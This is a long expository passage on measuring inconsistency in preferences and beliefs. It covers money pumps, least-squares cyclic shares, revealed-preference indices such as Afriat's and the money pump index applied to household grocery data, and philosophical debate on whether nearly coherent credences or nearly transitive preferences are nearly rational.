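The cyclic part can be positive even when a person has a perfect ranking. Suppose a hotel guest would pay $5 to have a sea view instead of a garden view, $4 to have a garden view instead of a view of the car park, and $8 to have the sea view instead of the car park. She has no cyclic triple and needs no reversals, but no scores fit her amounts, because the first two imply that the sea view is worth $9 more than the car park. Her cyclic share in the decomposition is about 0.3 per cent.

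An exploiter could use the missing dollar. The guest starts with a sea view, and he pays her $8 to move to the car park side. He then charges her $4 to move to the garden side and $5 to move back to the sea. She ends up in her original room with $1 less. (To make sure she accepts, he might have to improve each offer by a cent.)

In these trades, unlike in the standard money pump, the exploiter must pay her before he can profit. The argument therefore assumes that the least she would accept to give up the sea view equals the most she would pay to get it. Many people demand more to give something up than they would pay for it, and if she held out for $9, he would gain nothing. The argument also assumes that having $8 more would not change what the views are worth to her. If both assumptions hold, her preferences contain a cycle among combinations of a room and a sum of money, but not among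 the rooms themselves.

Jiang and colleagues compare the condition to one in currency markets. Exchange rates are consistent only if changing one currency into a second and then into a third gives the same result as changing it directly into the third. Otherwise, a dealer can profit by trading in a circle. Exchange rates multiply, but their logarithms add up as the guest's payments should.

The agent with four options has gaps of this kind too. She would pay $3 for A over B and $20 for B over D, but only $20 for A over D instead of $23. An exploiter could pay her to swap A for D, then sell her B and then A, and gain up to $3. He could gain up to $6 from the cycle among A, B and C without paying her anything, because she pays $1 for C, $2 for B and $3 for A. The other two triples are worth up to $2 and $1. When every pair has an amount, the cyclic sum of squares equals the sum of the squares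 of these gains divided by the number of options, which here is (36 + 9 + 4 + 1)/4 = 12.5.

This method needs actual dollar amounts, so researchers can't assign $1 to every preference. If they did, someone with a perfect ranking of four options would have a cyclic share of 17 per cent, because the top option would be worth only $1 more than the bottom one, even though the three steps between them add up to $3.

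### Half consistent or 99 per cent consistent

The agent is half consistent by Kendall and Babington Smith's coefficient and 99 per cent consistent by least squares. Most of the difference arises because the coefficient gives her $1 preference for C over A the same weight as her $20 preference for C over D, while least squares gives the second 400 times the weight of the first. If all her preferences were worth $1, her cyclic share by least squares would be 50 per cent.

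The triple count and the number of reversals reflect how few comparisons a cycle affects, while the least-squares share mainly reflects how little is at stake. The results also depend on which options a researcher includes. If we leave out D, the coefficient falls from 0.5 to 0, because the only remaining triple is cyclic. The cyclic share changes even more, as the next table shows for different amounts she might pay to avoid D.

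| She would pay to avoid D | Cyclic share |
|---|---|
| D not included | 86% |
| $2 | 48% |
| $20 | 1% |
| $200 | 0.01% |

Her preferences among A, B and C are the same in every row. A researcher could therefore make almost anyone look consistent by adding an option that person strongly dislikes, such as a broken chair in a study of armchairs. A small cyclic share is good evidence that a person's choices between very different options will follow the scores, but not that their choices between close options will. A researcher who wants to know about A, B and C should calculate the share for those three alone.

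Some of the results do not depend on D. However much the agent would pay to avoid D, she has one cyclic triple, and she can restore a ranking with one reversal, by giving up a $1 preference.

| Question | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| How many sets of three options have no best member? | cyclic triples | 1 of 4 |
| How many answers must change to leave a ranking? | fewest reversals | 1 of 6 |
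| How much must she give up to have a ranking? | cheapest reversal | $1 |
| How well do scores fit the amounts she would pay? | cyclic share | about 1% |
| How much can one round of trades cost her? | sum around the cycle | up to $6 |

The last figure assumes that she decides on each trade without considering later ones. Economists have other indices that also express inconsistency as an amount of money, for purchases made at varying prices.

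None of these results shows how often the agent would repeat her cycle, because she has given each answer only once. With repeated choices, researchers can replace the dollar amounts with a number based on how often she chooses one option over the other. *The Network HHD* (2020) uses the logarithm of the odds. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A 99 per cent of the time, the cyclic part measures 7.96. If each wins 51 per cent of the time, it measures 0.07. Both cases have the same triple count and number of reversals. But averages can hide a cycle that changes direction, as in Birnbaum's example of a person whose answers formed a cycle in every round. If her rounds had been split evenly between the two directions, her cyclic part would have been zero.

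## Measuring inconsistency in money

The agent with four options had to say how much she would pay for each exchange. Economists who study shoppers often don't need to ask, because a record of what someone bought as prices changed contains similar information. They can use the record to calculate how much money an exploiter could have made from the shopper, and treat that amount as a measure of how far the shopper's choices depart from a consistent ranking.

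### What purchases reveal

*Money Pumps and Bounded Rationality* (Lanier, Polisson and Quah, 2024) begins with a consumer who buys two goods, say apples and pears, at two sets of prices.

| Week | Apple | Pear | She buys | She pays | The other week's basket would have cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1 | $2 | 1 apple, 2 pears | $5 | $4 |
| 2 | $2 | $1 | 2 apples, 1 pear | $5 | $4 |

In both weeks she buys more of whichever fruit is more expensive. An exploiter who starts with her first basket in stock can profit from this. In week 1 he sells her that basket for $5 and buys the other for $4. In week 2 he sells her the other basket for $5 and buys the first again for $4. He ends with the same stock and $2 more. The shopper could have saved the same $2 by buying each basket in the other week.

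This exploiter sells at the going price, unlike the one in the philosophers' money pump, who makes special offers. Economists calculate the profit from these sales afterwards, so it doesn't matter whether the buyer could have foreseen it.

One basket is *revealed preferred* to another if the shopper bought it when the other cost no more. The preference is strict if the other cost less, because she could have bought the other and had money left over. By this test, she strictly prefers each basket in the table to the other.

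The *generalised axiom of revealed preference*, or GARP, rules out such records. It requires that if a chain of revealed preferences leads from one basket to another, the shopper never strictly reveals the opposite preference. So a loop satisfies GARP only if, at every step, the next basket would have cost exactly what she spent.

The economist Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that a finite record of purchases satisfies GARP exactly when some well-behaved utility function fits it. A function fits if it rates each basket the buyer chose at least as highly as any other basket she could have bought for the same money. It is well-behaved if it rises with the quantity of each good, has no sudden jumps and is concave, so that extra units never add value at an increasing rate.

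Purchases leave many pairs of baskets uncompared, because a shopper's choice doesn't show how she ranks it against baskets she could not afford. GARP is therefore close to Jeffrey's requirement that an agent be able to fill in missing comparisons without contradiction. GARP can also be very easy to satisfy. If a shopper could afford everything in the second week that she could afford in the first, and more, she cannot violate GARP as long as she spends both budgets in full.

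### A profit from a consistent shopper

An exploiter can sometimes make money from someone who satisfies GARP. In Lanier and colleagues' second example, both fruits cost $1 in the first week and $2 in the second. The shopper buys one of each in the first week and two of each in the second.

The exploiter sells her the small basket for $2 in the first week and buys the large one for $4, losing $2. In the second week he sells her the large basket for $8 and buys the small one for $4, gaining $4. Overall he makes $2, as before. But her record satisfies GARP, because the large basket would have cost twice what she spent in the first week, so her purchase then does not reveal a preference for the small one.

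Lanier and colleagues suggest the goods might be festive ones, which people want more of in the festive season even at higher prices. Buying the large basket early would have saved her money but been no use if she wanted the feast in the second week.

The hotel guest whose payments did not add up was in a similar position. She had a perfect ranking of the rooms, and the exploiter had to pay her before he could profit. Lanier and colleagues exclude such cases by defining a *constrained* money pump, in which the exploiter is not allowed to lose money in any period. A constrained pump makes a profit exactly when the record violates GARP.

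### Three indices

A record either passes or fails GARP, so economists have developed indices to measure how badly it fails. In *Testing for Rationality with Consumption Data*, Dean and Martin (2011) compare two shoppers who each spend $10 on two goods on two occasions.

| Prices | Ann buys | Ben buys |
|---|---|---|
| $2 and $2 | 1 and 4 | 2 and 3 |
| $3 and $1 | 3 and 1 | 3 and 1 |

Ann and Ben (names added here) both violate GARP. Ann could have saved $2 on the first occasion by buying her second basket for $8, and $3 on the second by buying her first basket for $7. Ben could have saved $2 and $1.

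- **Afriat's efficiency index.** Count a purchase as revealing a preference only if the alternative cost no more than a share e of what the shopper spent. Start with e at 1 and lower it until the violations disappear. The index is the value of e at that point.
- **The Houtman–Maks index.** Find the largest set of purchases that satisfies GARP, and divide its size by the total number of purchases.
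- **The money pump index.** For each violation, divide the exploiter's profit by what the shopper spent on the purchases involved. Echenique, Lee and Shum (2011), in *The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations*, introduced this index and summarise a household's violations by their mean or median.

| Index | Ann | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Afriat | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Houtman–Maks | 0.5 | 0.5 |
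| Money pump | 25% | 15% |

A high score means greater consistency on the first two indices and less on the third. Like a count of reversals, the Houtman–Maks index does not reflect how much is at stake. Dean and Martin therefore weight each revealed preference by the saving the shopper passed up, and find the set with the lowest total weight whose removal leaves no violation. That total is $2 for Ann and $1 for Ben, or 10 and 5 per cent of their spending.

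*Ever since Ellsberg* (2026) explains that a shopper with an Afriat index of 0.9 wastes up to 10 per cent of each budget through inconsistent choices. *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) connects the index to the just-noticeable difference. If a shopper's index is 0.95, some utility function rates each basket she chose above any that was then more than 5 per cent cheaper. She resembles someone who can't notice differences below a threshold, except that her threshold is a share of her budget.

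### When the indices disagree

Afriat's index depends only on how far e must fall to break each loop at its weakest point. If Ann had passed up a saving of $6 instead of $3 on the second occasion, her Afriat index would still be 0.8, but her money pump index would rise to 40 per cent.

Echenique and colleagues give an extreme example with three purchases. With one choice of numbers, and quantities multiplied by 100 for readability, it looks like this:

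| Purchase | Prices | Basket | She spends | The next basket in the loop would have cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10 and $0.10 | 1 and 0 | $10 | $10 |
| 2 | $0.10 and $10 | 0.99 and 0.99 | $10 | $10 |
| 3 | $1 and $1 | 100 and 0 | $100 | $1 |

The exploiter's profit around the loop is $99 on spending of $120, so the money pump index is 82.5 per cent. More extreme prices can bring it arbitrarily close to 100 per cent. Afriat's index is 1, the score of a perfectly consistent shopper, because any reduction in e removes the first two revealed preferences and, with them, every violation.

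Both results make sense, because the shopper's loss is large but a small change in prices would remove the evidence of inconsistency. She could have bought 100 units of the first good for $10 at the second set of prices, but later paid $100 for them. If the alternatives to her first two purchases had each cost a cent more, she could not have afforded them, and her record would satisfy GARP. The money pump index is more informative about how much money an inconsistency could cost her, while Afriat's index is more informative about how small an error in the record could explain it.

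### The grocery bills of 494 households

Echenique and colleagues applied their index to supermarket scanner data from four grocery stores in a large city in the American Midwest. The data covered the purchases of 494 households over 104 weeks, from June 1991 to June 1993. To limit the effect of stockpiling, they combined each household's food purchases into 26 periods of four weeks.

Of the 494 households, 396 violated GARP. All but one of these had a violation between just two periods. But violations were rare within each record, averaging about three among 325 possible pairs. The money pump index averaged about 6 per cent of food spending, or $12.80 for a household with the average monthly bill of $213. Few households had an index above 10 per cent. Poorer, older and less educated households tended to have more severe violations.

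Changing tastes could also cause violations, so Echenique and colleagues looked at ice cream, which people buy more of in summer. The index averaged 1.5 per cent when they compared summer with winter and 2.2 per cent when they compared winter with spring. If seasonal tastes had caused the violations, the summer-winter figure should have been larger.

They then tested whether errors in the recorded prices could explain the violations. Suppose a household buys baskets x₁ and x₂ at recorded prices p₁ and p₂. The exploiter's profit is

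(p₁ − p₂) · (x₁ − x₂),

where the dot means multiplying each price difference by the matching quantity difference and adding the results. If the household maximises utility at the true prices, and an extra dollar is worth the same to it in both periods, the same expression calculated with the true prices cannot be positive. Any profit must then come from the errors, and the researchers can compare it with the profit that random errors of a given size would produce.

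The stores recorded shelf prices, but shoppers with coupons sometimes paid less. Echenique and colleagues therefore used the spread of coupon discounts, about 1.1 cents per unit, as the typical error in a recorded price. At the 5 per cent level, they could not reject rationality for any violation. They could reject it for about 5 per cent of violations only by assuming errors a fifth as large.

This is weak evidence that the households were rational, because the test has low power, meaning it often misses real inconsistency. It compares each profit with the most that errors could contribute, so it rejects rationality less often than its nominal level implies. Also, when Echenique and colleagues replaced the real purchases with random ones that used up the same budgets, only three or four of the 494 households violated GARP on average. They argue that random spending is a poor benchmark because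 it can look very close to rational, but households that spent at random on these budgets would still nearly always have passed.

Dean and Martin reached a less favourable conclusion from two years of purchases by 977 households in the Denver area, finding them only moderately more consistent than chance. Removing all the violations would have cost these households 0.16 per cent of their spending on average, and never more than 2.68 per cent. But the average was only 0.45 per cent for simulated shoppers who spent the same budgets at random.

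### Why the exploiter's profit measures waste

Echenique and colleagues describe their exploiter as a fictional character, which raises the question of why his profit should matter. Lanier and colleagues answer it with a theorem. They let him choose the best plan for the whole record, selling the shopper each basket in the period when she bought it and buying every basket exactly once, in whatever periods suit him. The most he can make equals two measures of what she loses by her own standards:

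- **Wasted money.** Choose a utility function and add up the value of all her baskets. Find how much less she could have spent to reach the same total.
- **Lost utility.** Measure utility in dollars and subtract what she paid. In each period, find how much better she could have done at those prices, and add up the shortfalls.

In both cases, the measure uses the utility function that makes the loss smallest. For the shopper who bought the more expensive fruit, the exploiter's profit and both losses are each $2.

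The proof for wasted money has two parts. First, the exploiter's plan shows how the shopper could have bought the same baskets for less by buying them in different periods. The baskets' total value would be the same under any utility function, so her waste is at least as large as his profit. Second, once he has found the best plan, no further rearrangement can save money, or he would have used it. Lanier and colleagues show that some utility function makes the rearranged purchases optimal, so under that function she could have saved exactly his profit. The proof for lost utility is similar.

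A second version of the theorem applies to GARP. In this version, the exploiter may not lose money in any period, and the shopper may not spend more in any period than she actually did. The three amounts are again equal, and they are zero exactly when the record satisfies GARP. The festive shopper's record satisfies GARP, so the exploiter's profit is zero under these constraints, although it is $2 without them.

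The theorem shows that, even if nobody ever exploits the shopper, the profit an exploiter could make measures how much less she could have spent and still done as well. This assumes that a basket is worth the same to her in every period, and that she adds those values together. The amount is also a minimum, because it is based on the utility function that makes her purchases look least wasteful, which may not be her own.

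Averaging the money pump index over violations can give odd results that don't arise with the total. Lanier and colleagues add a third purchase to the first example, five-thirds of each fruit at the second week's prices. The record then contains four violations, worth $2, $1, $2 and $1, for an average of $1.50. A tiny change to the third purchase removes the two $1 violations. The shopper is now more consistent, but her average rises to $2. An exploiter could make at most $2 both before and after the change.

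### Too many loops to count

The average is also hard to calculate. A record with 26 periods has about 44 million billion billion possible loops, so Echenique and colleagues checked only those with two, three or four purchases. Smeulders, Cherchye and colleagues (2013) showed in a comment on their paper, *The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations*, that the mean and median are computationally hard to find. They proposed using the largest and smallest values instead, which a computer can find efficiently. Lanier and colleagues' total is also quick to compute with linear programming.

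The most money an exploiter can make from a single loop can differ from the total they can make. In another of Lanier and colleagues' examples, the most profitable single loop yields $5, but the exploiter can make $8 by using two separate loops worth $4 each.

*Tractable Estimation of the Money Pump Index* (Kader 2026) estimates the mean by sampling. The method puts a household's periods in random order and turns each consecutive stretch into a loop by returning from its last period to its first. It then adds every pair of periods not already included. For 26 periods this produces 625 loops, and the calculation ignores those that do not violate GARP. Short loops turn up in more orderings than long ones, so Kader gives them less weight. As the number of random orderings grows, the estimate approaches the true mean.

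For the same 396 households, Kader estimates a mean index of 6.07 per cent, compared with 6.10 per cent from short loops alone. Leaving out the longer loops therefore made almost no difference to the original result. The largest and smallest values were less informative, averaging 9.4 and 3.4 per cent. Sampling could still fail on a record whose only violations were very long loops, because random orderings would rarely find them.

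### Mistakes in long records

None of these indices distinguishes inconsistent preferences from consistent preferences with occasional mistakes. Dembo (2019), in *Rationality and Error in Individual Choice Data*, proves that if every choice has some chance of error, a long enough record will almost certainly violate GARP, even if the person's true preferences are consistent. Failing the test alone is therefore weaker evidence about a person's preferences as the number of choices grows.

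Dembo finds a different statistical fault in each of three indices:

- Afriat's index is sensitive to outliers, so a single bad mistake can determine the score of an otherwise consistent record. Adding choices can never raise the index, which makes it misleading to compare people with records of different lengths.
- A variant by the economist Hal Varian, which allows a different e for each purchase, does not reliably identify the amount of error.
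- The Houtman–Maks index underestimates the number of mistakes, because some mistakes happen not to create a violation.

Dembo instead estimates the share of a person's choices that are mistakes, assuming that the rest come from a consistent ranking. The data came from an experiment in which 47 people each divided tokens between two risky assets 50 times. The middle half of participants had estimated error rates between about 5 and 14 per cent. These estimates may be too low, because in simulations where 30 per cent of choices were mistakes, the method usually gave about 27 per cent. Since the method assumes that a consistent ranking exists, it cannot show that a person has one.

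### The same score in two settings

Afriat's index is still commonly used despite these problems. *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (2025) reports it for the budget choices of four language models. *Ever since Ellsberg* uses it to compare theories of choice under uncertainty, and reports broadly the same conclusions from a measure of how far choices would have to move along the budget line to become consistent.

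Chen and colleagues tested whether such scores reflect a general ability to choose consistently. They studied 1,055 regular customers of a supermarket chain in southern China, using two years of monthly purchases of meat and vegetables. In an experiment, the same people also made 22 choices about how to divide tokens between two accounts, only one of which would pay out.

| | Supermarket | Experiment |
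|---|---|---|
| Average Afriat index | 0.946 | 0.941 |
| No violations of GARP | 15.5% | 28.2% |
| Distinguishable from random choice | 23% | 77% |

The average scores were almost identical, but a person's score in one setting did not predict their score in the other. This was true of Afriat's index, the Houtman–Maks index, the money pump index and a version of Dean and Martin's measure. Within each setting the four indices mostly agreed, with an average rank correlation of 0.81, so the choice of index mattered much less than the choice of setting.

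For the last row of the table, Chen and colleagues shuffled, across months or rounds, the shares of the budget that a person had spent on each good. They counted the person as distinguishable from a random chooser if fewer than 5 per cent of the shuffled records scored higher than the real one. Most people passed this test in the experiment, but fewer than a quarter did in the supermarket.

The remaining customers did not necessarily shop at random. Someone who spends nearly the same share of her budget on meat every month comes close to maximising a simple utility function. But because her monthly shares are nearly equal, shuffling them barely changes her score, so the test cannot distinguish her from a random chooser.

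## Whether nearly transitive means nearly rational

The film-goer whose answers fit one ranking in 44 cases out of 45 still has a cycle. On an all-or-nothing view such as Gustafsson's, this makes her preferences irrational, however few comparisons the cycle involves and however little is at stake in them. On a graded view, she is much closer to being rational than someone who answers by tossing a coin, and there is some value in being closer.

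The two views are compatible up to a point. Someone who calls every cycle irrational can admit that some cycles are worse than others, just as driving at 31 miles an hour in a 30 zone breaks the speed limit but is less dangerous than driving at 60. The harder question is whether getting closer to transitivity is an improvement for an agent who never fully achieves it. Jackson, in *Settling the Unsettled*, explains this question with a distinction drawn by the philosopher Julia Staffel. The runner-up for a dream job gains nothing by coming second, but someone learning a language benefits from each improvement, even if they never become fluent.

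### Nearly coherent beliefs

Philosophers have developed the graded view mainly for credences, or degrees of belief. A person's credences are *coherent* if they obey the laws of probability. Nobody fully manages this, because it would require certainty about every logical truth, including theorems nobody has yet proved. Lyle Zynda argued in 1996 that coherence can still matter as an ideal. He compared it to the specification for a cylindrical machine part. No machinist can make a perfect cylinder, but the part works better the closer it is to one.

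The comparison holds only if credences also work better as they get closer to coherence. In *Unsettled Thoughts* (2019), Staffel argues that they do. She considers two benefits of coherence, avoiding guaranteed losses and having accurate beliefs. For each, she argues that a person can have more or less of it, and that on some measure of distance, getting closer to coherence brings more of it.

*Degrees of incoherence, Dutch bookability & guidance value* (Konek 2022) illustrates both with a man called Joshua. He has a credence of 0.2 that a coin will land heads and 0.2 that it will land tails, although the two should add up to 1. He regards 20 cents as a fair price for a bet that pays $1 on heads, and for one that pays $1 on tails. A bookmaker who buys both bets from him pays 40 cents and collects $1 however the coin lands, so Joshua is certain to lose 60 cents, or 30 cents per bet.

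The Brier score measures the accuracy of credences. It is the sum of the squared gaps between each credence and the truth, which is 1 for whatever happens and 0 for whatever does not. A lower score is better. Joshua scores 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68, whichever way the coin lands. The nearest coherent credences are 0.5 and 0.5.

| Credences in heads and tails | Certain loss per bet | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
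| 0.2 and 0.2 | 30 cents | 0.68 |
| 0.35 and 0.35 | 15 cents | 0.545 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | none | 0.5 |

Joshua does better on both measures at every step, however the coin lands. Glauber De Bona and Staffel proved in 2017 that, for a broad class of accuracy scores, moving incoherent credences in a straight line towards the nearest coherent ones is certain to make them more accurate. They later showed that one way of approaching coherence both improves accuracy and reduces the guaranteed loss. So getting closer to coherence can be beneficial even for someone who never reaches it.

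The guarantee covers only some ways of becoming more coherent. Joshua could keep his credence of 0.2 in heads and raise his credence in tails to 0.5. This would also cut his certain loss to 15 cents per bet, but his Brier score would be 0.89 if the coin lands heads and 0.29 if it lands tails. He would be less incoherent, but not guaranteed to be more accurate.

Yet this may be the better change. Suppose Joshua knows that the coin lands heads only 20 per cent of the time. His credence in heads is then correct, so only his credence in tails needs to change. Raising it to 0.5 gives him an expected score of 0.41, compared with 0.545 if he moves both credences to 0.35. The philosopher James Joyce, who discussed the same case, pointed out that one set of credences being better than another is not a reason to adopt it. The weather is better in Churchill, Manitoba, than in Vostok, Antarctica, but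 that is no reason to move to Churchill. Joshua should adopt a credence of 0.2 in heads and 0.8 in tails.

The guaranteed route can also lead him to make a worse decision. Konek gives him a choice between two options:

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| F | 3 | 4 |
| G | −1 | 6 |

At the true chances, G is worth 4.6 on average and F is worth 3.8. G looks better to anyone whose credence in heads is below one-third. Joshua chooses G if he goes by his original credence in heads, but F if he moves it to 0.35.

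Konek concludes that a guaranteed loss is a reliable sign that something is wrong with a person's credences, but a poor measure of how well they guide action. A conspiracy theorist and an expert forecaster may both have coherent credences, and so avoid a guaranteed loss, yet the forecaster's credences lead to better decisions. For someone facing Joshua's coin, credences of 0.2 and 0.794 are slightly incoherent but still a better guide than 0.5 and 0.5.

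Konek therefore proposes to replace the size of the guaranteed loss with *guidance value*. This measures how far the choices a credence recommends fall short of the best available, averaged over the decisions a person might face. On any such measure, incoherent credences are certain to do worse than some coherent ones. If the measures of accuracy and guidance value are similar enough, some way of moving towards coherence is also guaranteed to increase both. He proves this for credences in a single proposition and its negation.

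He does not fully defend the requirement that the two measures be similar, and without it they can conflict. Suppose someone has a credence of 0.9 in rain and 0.2 in no rain, and measures accuracy with the spherical score and guidance value with the logarithmic score, both of which are standard. No small change towards coherence guarantees an improvement in both accuracy and guidance value.

### What carries over to preferences

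A credence that a coin will land heads can be accurate because there is a fact about whether it does. But if someone prefers coffee to tea, there may be no further fact for the preference to match. So the argument for preferences has to begin with the benefits of transitivity.

Protection from exploitation can come in degrees. Lanier and colleagues' theorem equates the money an exploiter could take from a shopper with the money she wastes by her own standards, so a shopper who is closer to consistency on that measure wastes less. But having few cycles doesn't guarantee a small loss. In the Ruinous Upfront Money Pump, a single cycle that persists at every price costs more than a million dollars. Konek's objection also applies here. A man who always prefers the lunch he will enjoy least has a perfectly transitive ranking, and no exploiter can pump him for money, but his preferences serve him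 badly.

Another benefit is having a best option. The film-goer lacks one on far fewer menus than her friend, who prefers his tenth film to his first, though each has only one misplaced answer. This benefit comes in degrees and does not depend on any fact about which films are better.

Accuracy becomes relevant if the options have values that a person's preferences are meant to track, such as the returns on three investments. De Bona and Staffel's result then has a close counterpart. Suppose an investor would pay $3 to have A instead of B, $2 to have B instead of C, and $1 to have C instead of A. The least-squares method removes the cyclic part of these amounts. She would then pay $1 to have A instead of B or C, and nothing to exchange B for C.

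Whatever the investments are really worth, this change lowers the sum of her squared errors by exactly 12. If all three are worth the same, the sum falls from 9 + 4 + 1 = 14 to 1 + 0 + 1 = 2. The reason is the same as in Joshua's case. The truth about a coin is always coherent, and the true differences in value between three investments always add up. Removing a part of her answer that no true answer could contain therefore brings her closer to every possible true answer.

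Smaller errors need not lead to better choices, though. Suppose A and B are worth the same and C is worth $1 more. Her total squared error falls from 18 to 6, but her preference for C over A was exactly right, and she has reversed it.

### How small losses add up

If a person never removes her cycles, the graded view depends on how much they harm her. Suppose an agent's preferences agree with a scale u up to ε, and u also measures how good the options are for her. In a single choice between two options, she loses at most ε, because she never prefers an option that is more than ε worse than the other.

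She can lose much more over a series of choices. Suppose she meets n options one at a time and always keeps whichever she prefers of the one she has and the new one. She makes n − 1 comparisons and can lose ε in each, so she may finish (n − 1)ε below the best option. She can't finish any lower, because when the best option appears, she either takes it or keeps one that is at most ε lower, and she loses at most ε in each later comparison.

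If ε is 1 and there are 101 options, she can lose 100. This happens if the options are worth 100, 99, 98 and so on down to 0, she is offered them in that order, and she prefers the less valuable one each time. She would never have exchanged the first option for the last directly. The self-torturer goes wrong in the same way if each setting is slightly worse for him than the one before.

Losses on that scale require an unlucky order or someone who chooses the order to exploit her. If the same 101 options arrived at random, the chance of her losing 5 or more would be below 1 per cent. To finish that low, she would have to meet the options worth 100, 98, 97, 96 and 95 in that order, possibly with others in between. The probability that five options arrive in a particular order is 1 in 120.

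She can also limit the loss by comparing the options differently. Suppose she has a strict preference between every two of them.

| Method | Comparisons | Most she can lose |
|---|---|---|
| keep the winner, one at a time | 100 | 100 |
| hold a knockout tournament | 100 | 7 |
| compare every pair and take the option with most wins | 5,050 | 2 |

A knockout among 101 options takes seven rounds. In each round, the best remaining option either advances or loses to one at most 1 below it, so the eventual winner is at most 7 below the best option.

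Comparing every pair gives a stronger guarantee. Let x be the option with the most wins, and suppose she prefers a better option, y, to x. Then x must beat some option z that beats y. Otherwise y would beat x and everything x beats, and so would have more wins. Since x is at most 1 below z, and z is at most 1 below y, x is at most 2 below y. The uncovered-choice rule gives the same guarantee for the same reason.

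An agent who is nearly transitive in this sense can therefore do nearly as well as a perfectly transitive one if she can see all the options and has time to compare them. If someone else decides what she sees and when, a small ε protects her much less. A small loss in each comparison guarantees a small loss overall only if few comparisons lead to the final choice.

### Repairing the wrong preference

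Even if small failures of transitivity can do harm, an agent may not do better by removing every cycle she notices. There is always more than one way to remove a cycle, and some ways make her choices worse. Suppose she prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, when A is best, B is second and C is worst. Reversing her preference for C over A corrects her only mistake, but reversing either of the others keeps that mistake and adds a second.

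| Preference she reverses | Resulting ranking | Mistaken preferences |
|---|---|---|
| none | none | 1 of 3 |
| C over A | A, B, C | 0 of 3 |
| A over B | B, C, A | 2 of 3 |
| B over C | C, A, B | 2 of 3 |

Each repair reverses one preference and makes her fully transitive, but only one leaves her with fewer mistaken preferences than she had with the cycle. Reversing "A over B" even moves the best option to the bottom of her ranking.

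If the cycle contains one mistaken preference, picking one of the three repairs at random would leave her with 1⅓ mistakes on average. If it contains two, a random repair would reduce the average to 1⅔. If all six true rankings are equally likely, she has 1½ mistakes on average both before and after a random repair, so transitivity alone does not make her preferences any more likely to be right.

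A random repair does harm if her preferences are usually right. Suppose each comparison has an independent 90 per cent chance of being correct. When three such comparisons form a cycle, they contain 1.1 mistakes on average, and a random repair increases this to about 1.37. The repair would protect her from money pumps over these options and give her a best choice from every menu of them, but she would choose the worse of two options more often.

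To do better, she needs evidence about which preference is mistaken. She could give up the one with the least money at stake, or the one she has repeated least consistently, as in the methods for finding the nearest ranking. Both are only clues, since a person can be right about a small difference and wrong about a large one.

Nissan-Rozen (2010), in *Can an irrational agent reason himself to rationality?*, identifies a difficulty in using beliefs about value to repair intransitive preferences. He considers an agent who accepts transitivity, notices that his preferences violate it, and believes that some options are better than others regardless of what he prefers. It seems reasonable that these beliefs should influence how he repairs his preferences. But Nissan-Rozen proves that if there are infinitely many options and this influence satisfies two natural conditions, the agent must end up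 indifferent between all but two of the options.

That is a ranking, but it is useless for nearly every choice. The result requires infinitely many options, so it does not apply to someone whose preferences cycle among three job offers. It still weakens the hope for a general rule, because any rule that also works for infinite sets must violate at least one of two conditions that look harmless.

Staffel avoids part of the problem by limiting her theory to evaluating thinkers from the outside. It isn't meant to tell them how to change their credences, which she thinks depends largely on psychology and teaching. Jackson finds this disappointing in a theory meant for imperfect people, who would like to use it to improve their own reasoning. She compares the question to one in ethics, where philosophers ask what people should do without first settling how to teach children to do it. The three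 possible repairs to preferences support Staffel's caution, because an observer can correctly call all three results transitive without knowing which one to recommend.

### Luck and graded scores

In *Approximate Coherentism and Luck*, Babic argues that graded scores can mislead even as evaluations. He thinks that if two people start with different degrees of coherence, receive the same evidence and respond to it equally carefully, the evidence should not change which of them counts as more rational.

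In his example, Ada and Bill (names added here) each spread credence over all values from 0 to 1 of θ, the chance that a coin will land tails. Ada's credence at each value is 1/(1 − θ), and Bill's is 1/√(θ(1 − θ)). If they were coherent, each person's credences would total 1. They then toss the coin once and update by multiplying each credence by the probability of the result given θ, which is θ for tails and 1 − θ for heads.

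| | Total at the start | After tails | After heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | infinite | infinite | 1 |
| Bill | 3.14 | 1.57 | 1.57 |

Bill is closer to coherence at the start and stays closer if the coin lands tails. If it lands heads, Ada becomes perfectly coherent, and so more coherent than Bill. Both have followed the same rule, and neither controls how the coin lands. Babic concludes that after learning, it matters whether a person's credences can be rescaled to total 1, not how far their total is from 1.

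Babic's objection depends largely on how incoherent people should update. Ordinarily, a person would rescale their credences after the toss, which would make Bill coherent as well. Babic leaves out this step because it would erase the incoherence that the score is meant to measure. De Bona and Staffel (2021), in *Updating Incoherent Credences*, point out that the standard rule for learning from evidence is not defined for people who are already incoherent, and they propose a requirement for updating plans that applies to everyone. Babic's objection also applies only to the argument from accuracy, since he accepts that reducing incoherence reduces a person's exposure to guaranteed losses.

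Scores for preferences depend more directly on luck, because they can change with the options available even when nobody has reconsidered anything. If the last of the ten films is no longer on offer, the film-goer's friend has a perfect ranking of the other nine, while she still has her cycle. She has a perfect ranking if the fourth film is removed instead, but he still has seven of his eight cyclic triples.

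The cinema's change of programme made one of them's preferences easier to act on, but it would be strange to say that it made that person more rational. A graded score is more defensible as a measure of how easy someone's preferences are to act on. Someone who interprets it this way should expect it to change with the options available.

### When a better method produces cycles

The comparisons so far take a person's preferences as given, but people also have to decide how to form preferences with limited time and attention. Thorstad argues in *The accuracy-coherence tradeoff in cognition* that the methods that lead to the best decisions are often not the most coherent.

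He illustrates this with three cars, all with automatic transmission.

| | Price | Safety rating |
|---|---|---|
| Car A | $19,000 | 4 stars |
| Car B | $18,600 | 2.5 stars |
| Car C | $17,800 | 1 star |

A buyer could choose the cheaper car and consider safety only if the prices were equal. This *lexicographic* rule always ranks the cars C, B, A, so it never produces a cycle. Or she could ignore price differences below $1,000 and choose the safer car in those cases. She would then prefer A to B and B to C, but C to A, because A costs $1,200 more than C. Tversky studied this second rule, and the employer used it to compare IQ scores.

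Suppose each star is worth $1,000 to her. Then, after allowing for price, A is worth $1,100 more to her than B, and B is worth $700 more than C. The rule that ignores small price differences gets two of the three comparisons right, while the lexicographic rule gets none right. In this case, the buyer with cyclic preferences makes better decisions than the buyer with transitive ones.

She could avoid both kinds of mistake by putting a value on each star and adding the values. This is easy with three cars and two attributes, so the example does not show that a sensible buyer should accept a cycle. Thorstad replies that people often cannot consider all the relevant information. They need rules for when to stop looking, and if they look further only when two options are close, they will use different information for different pairs.

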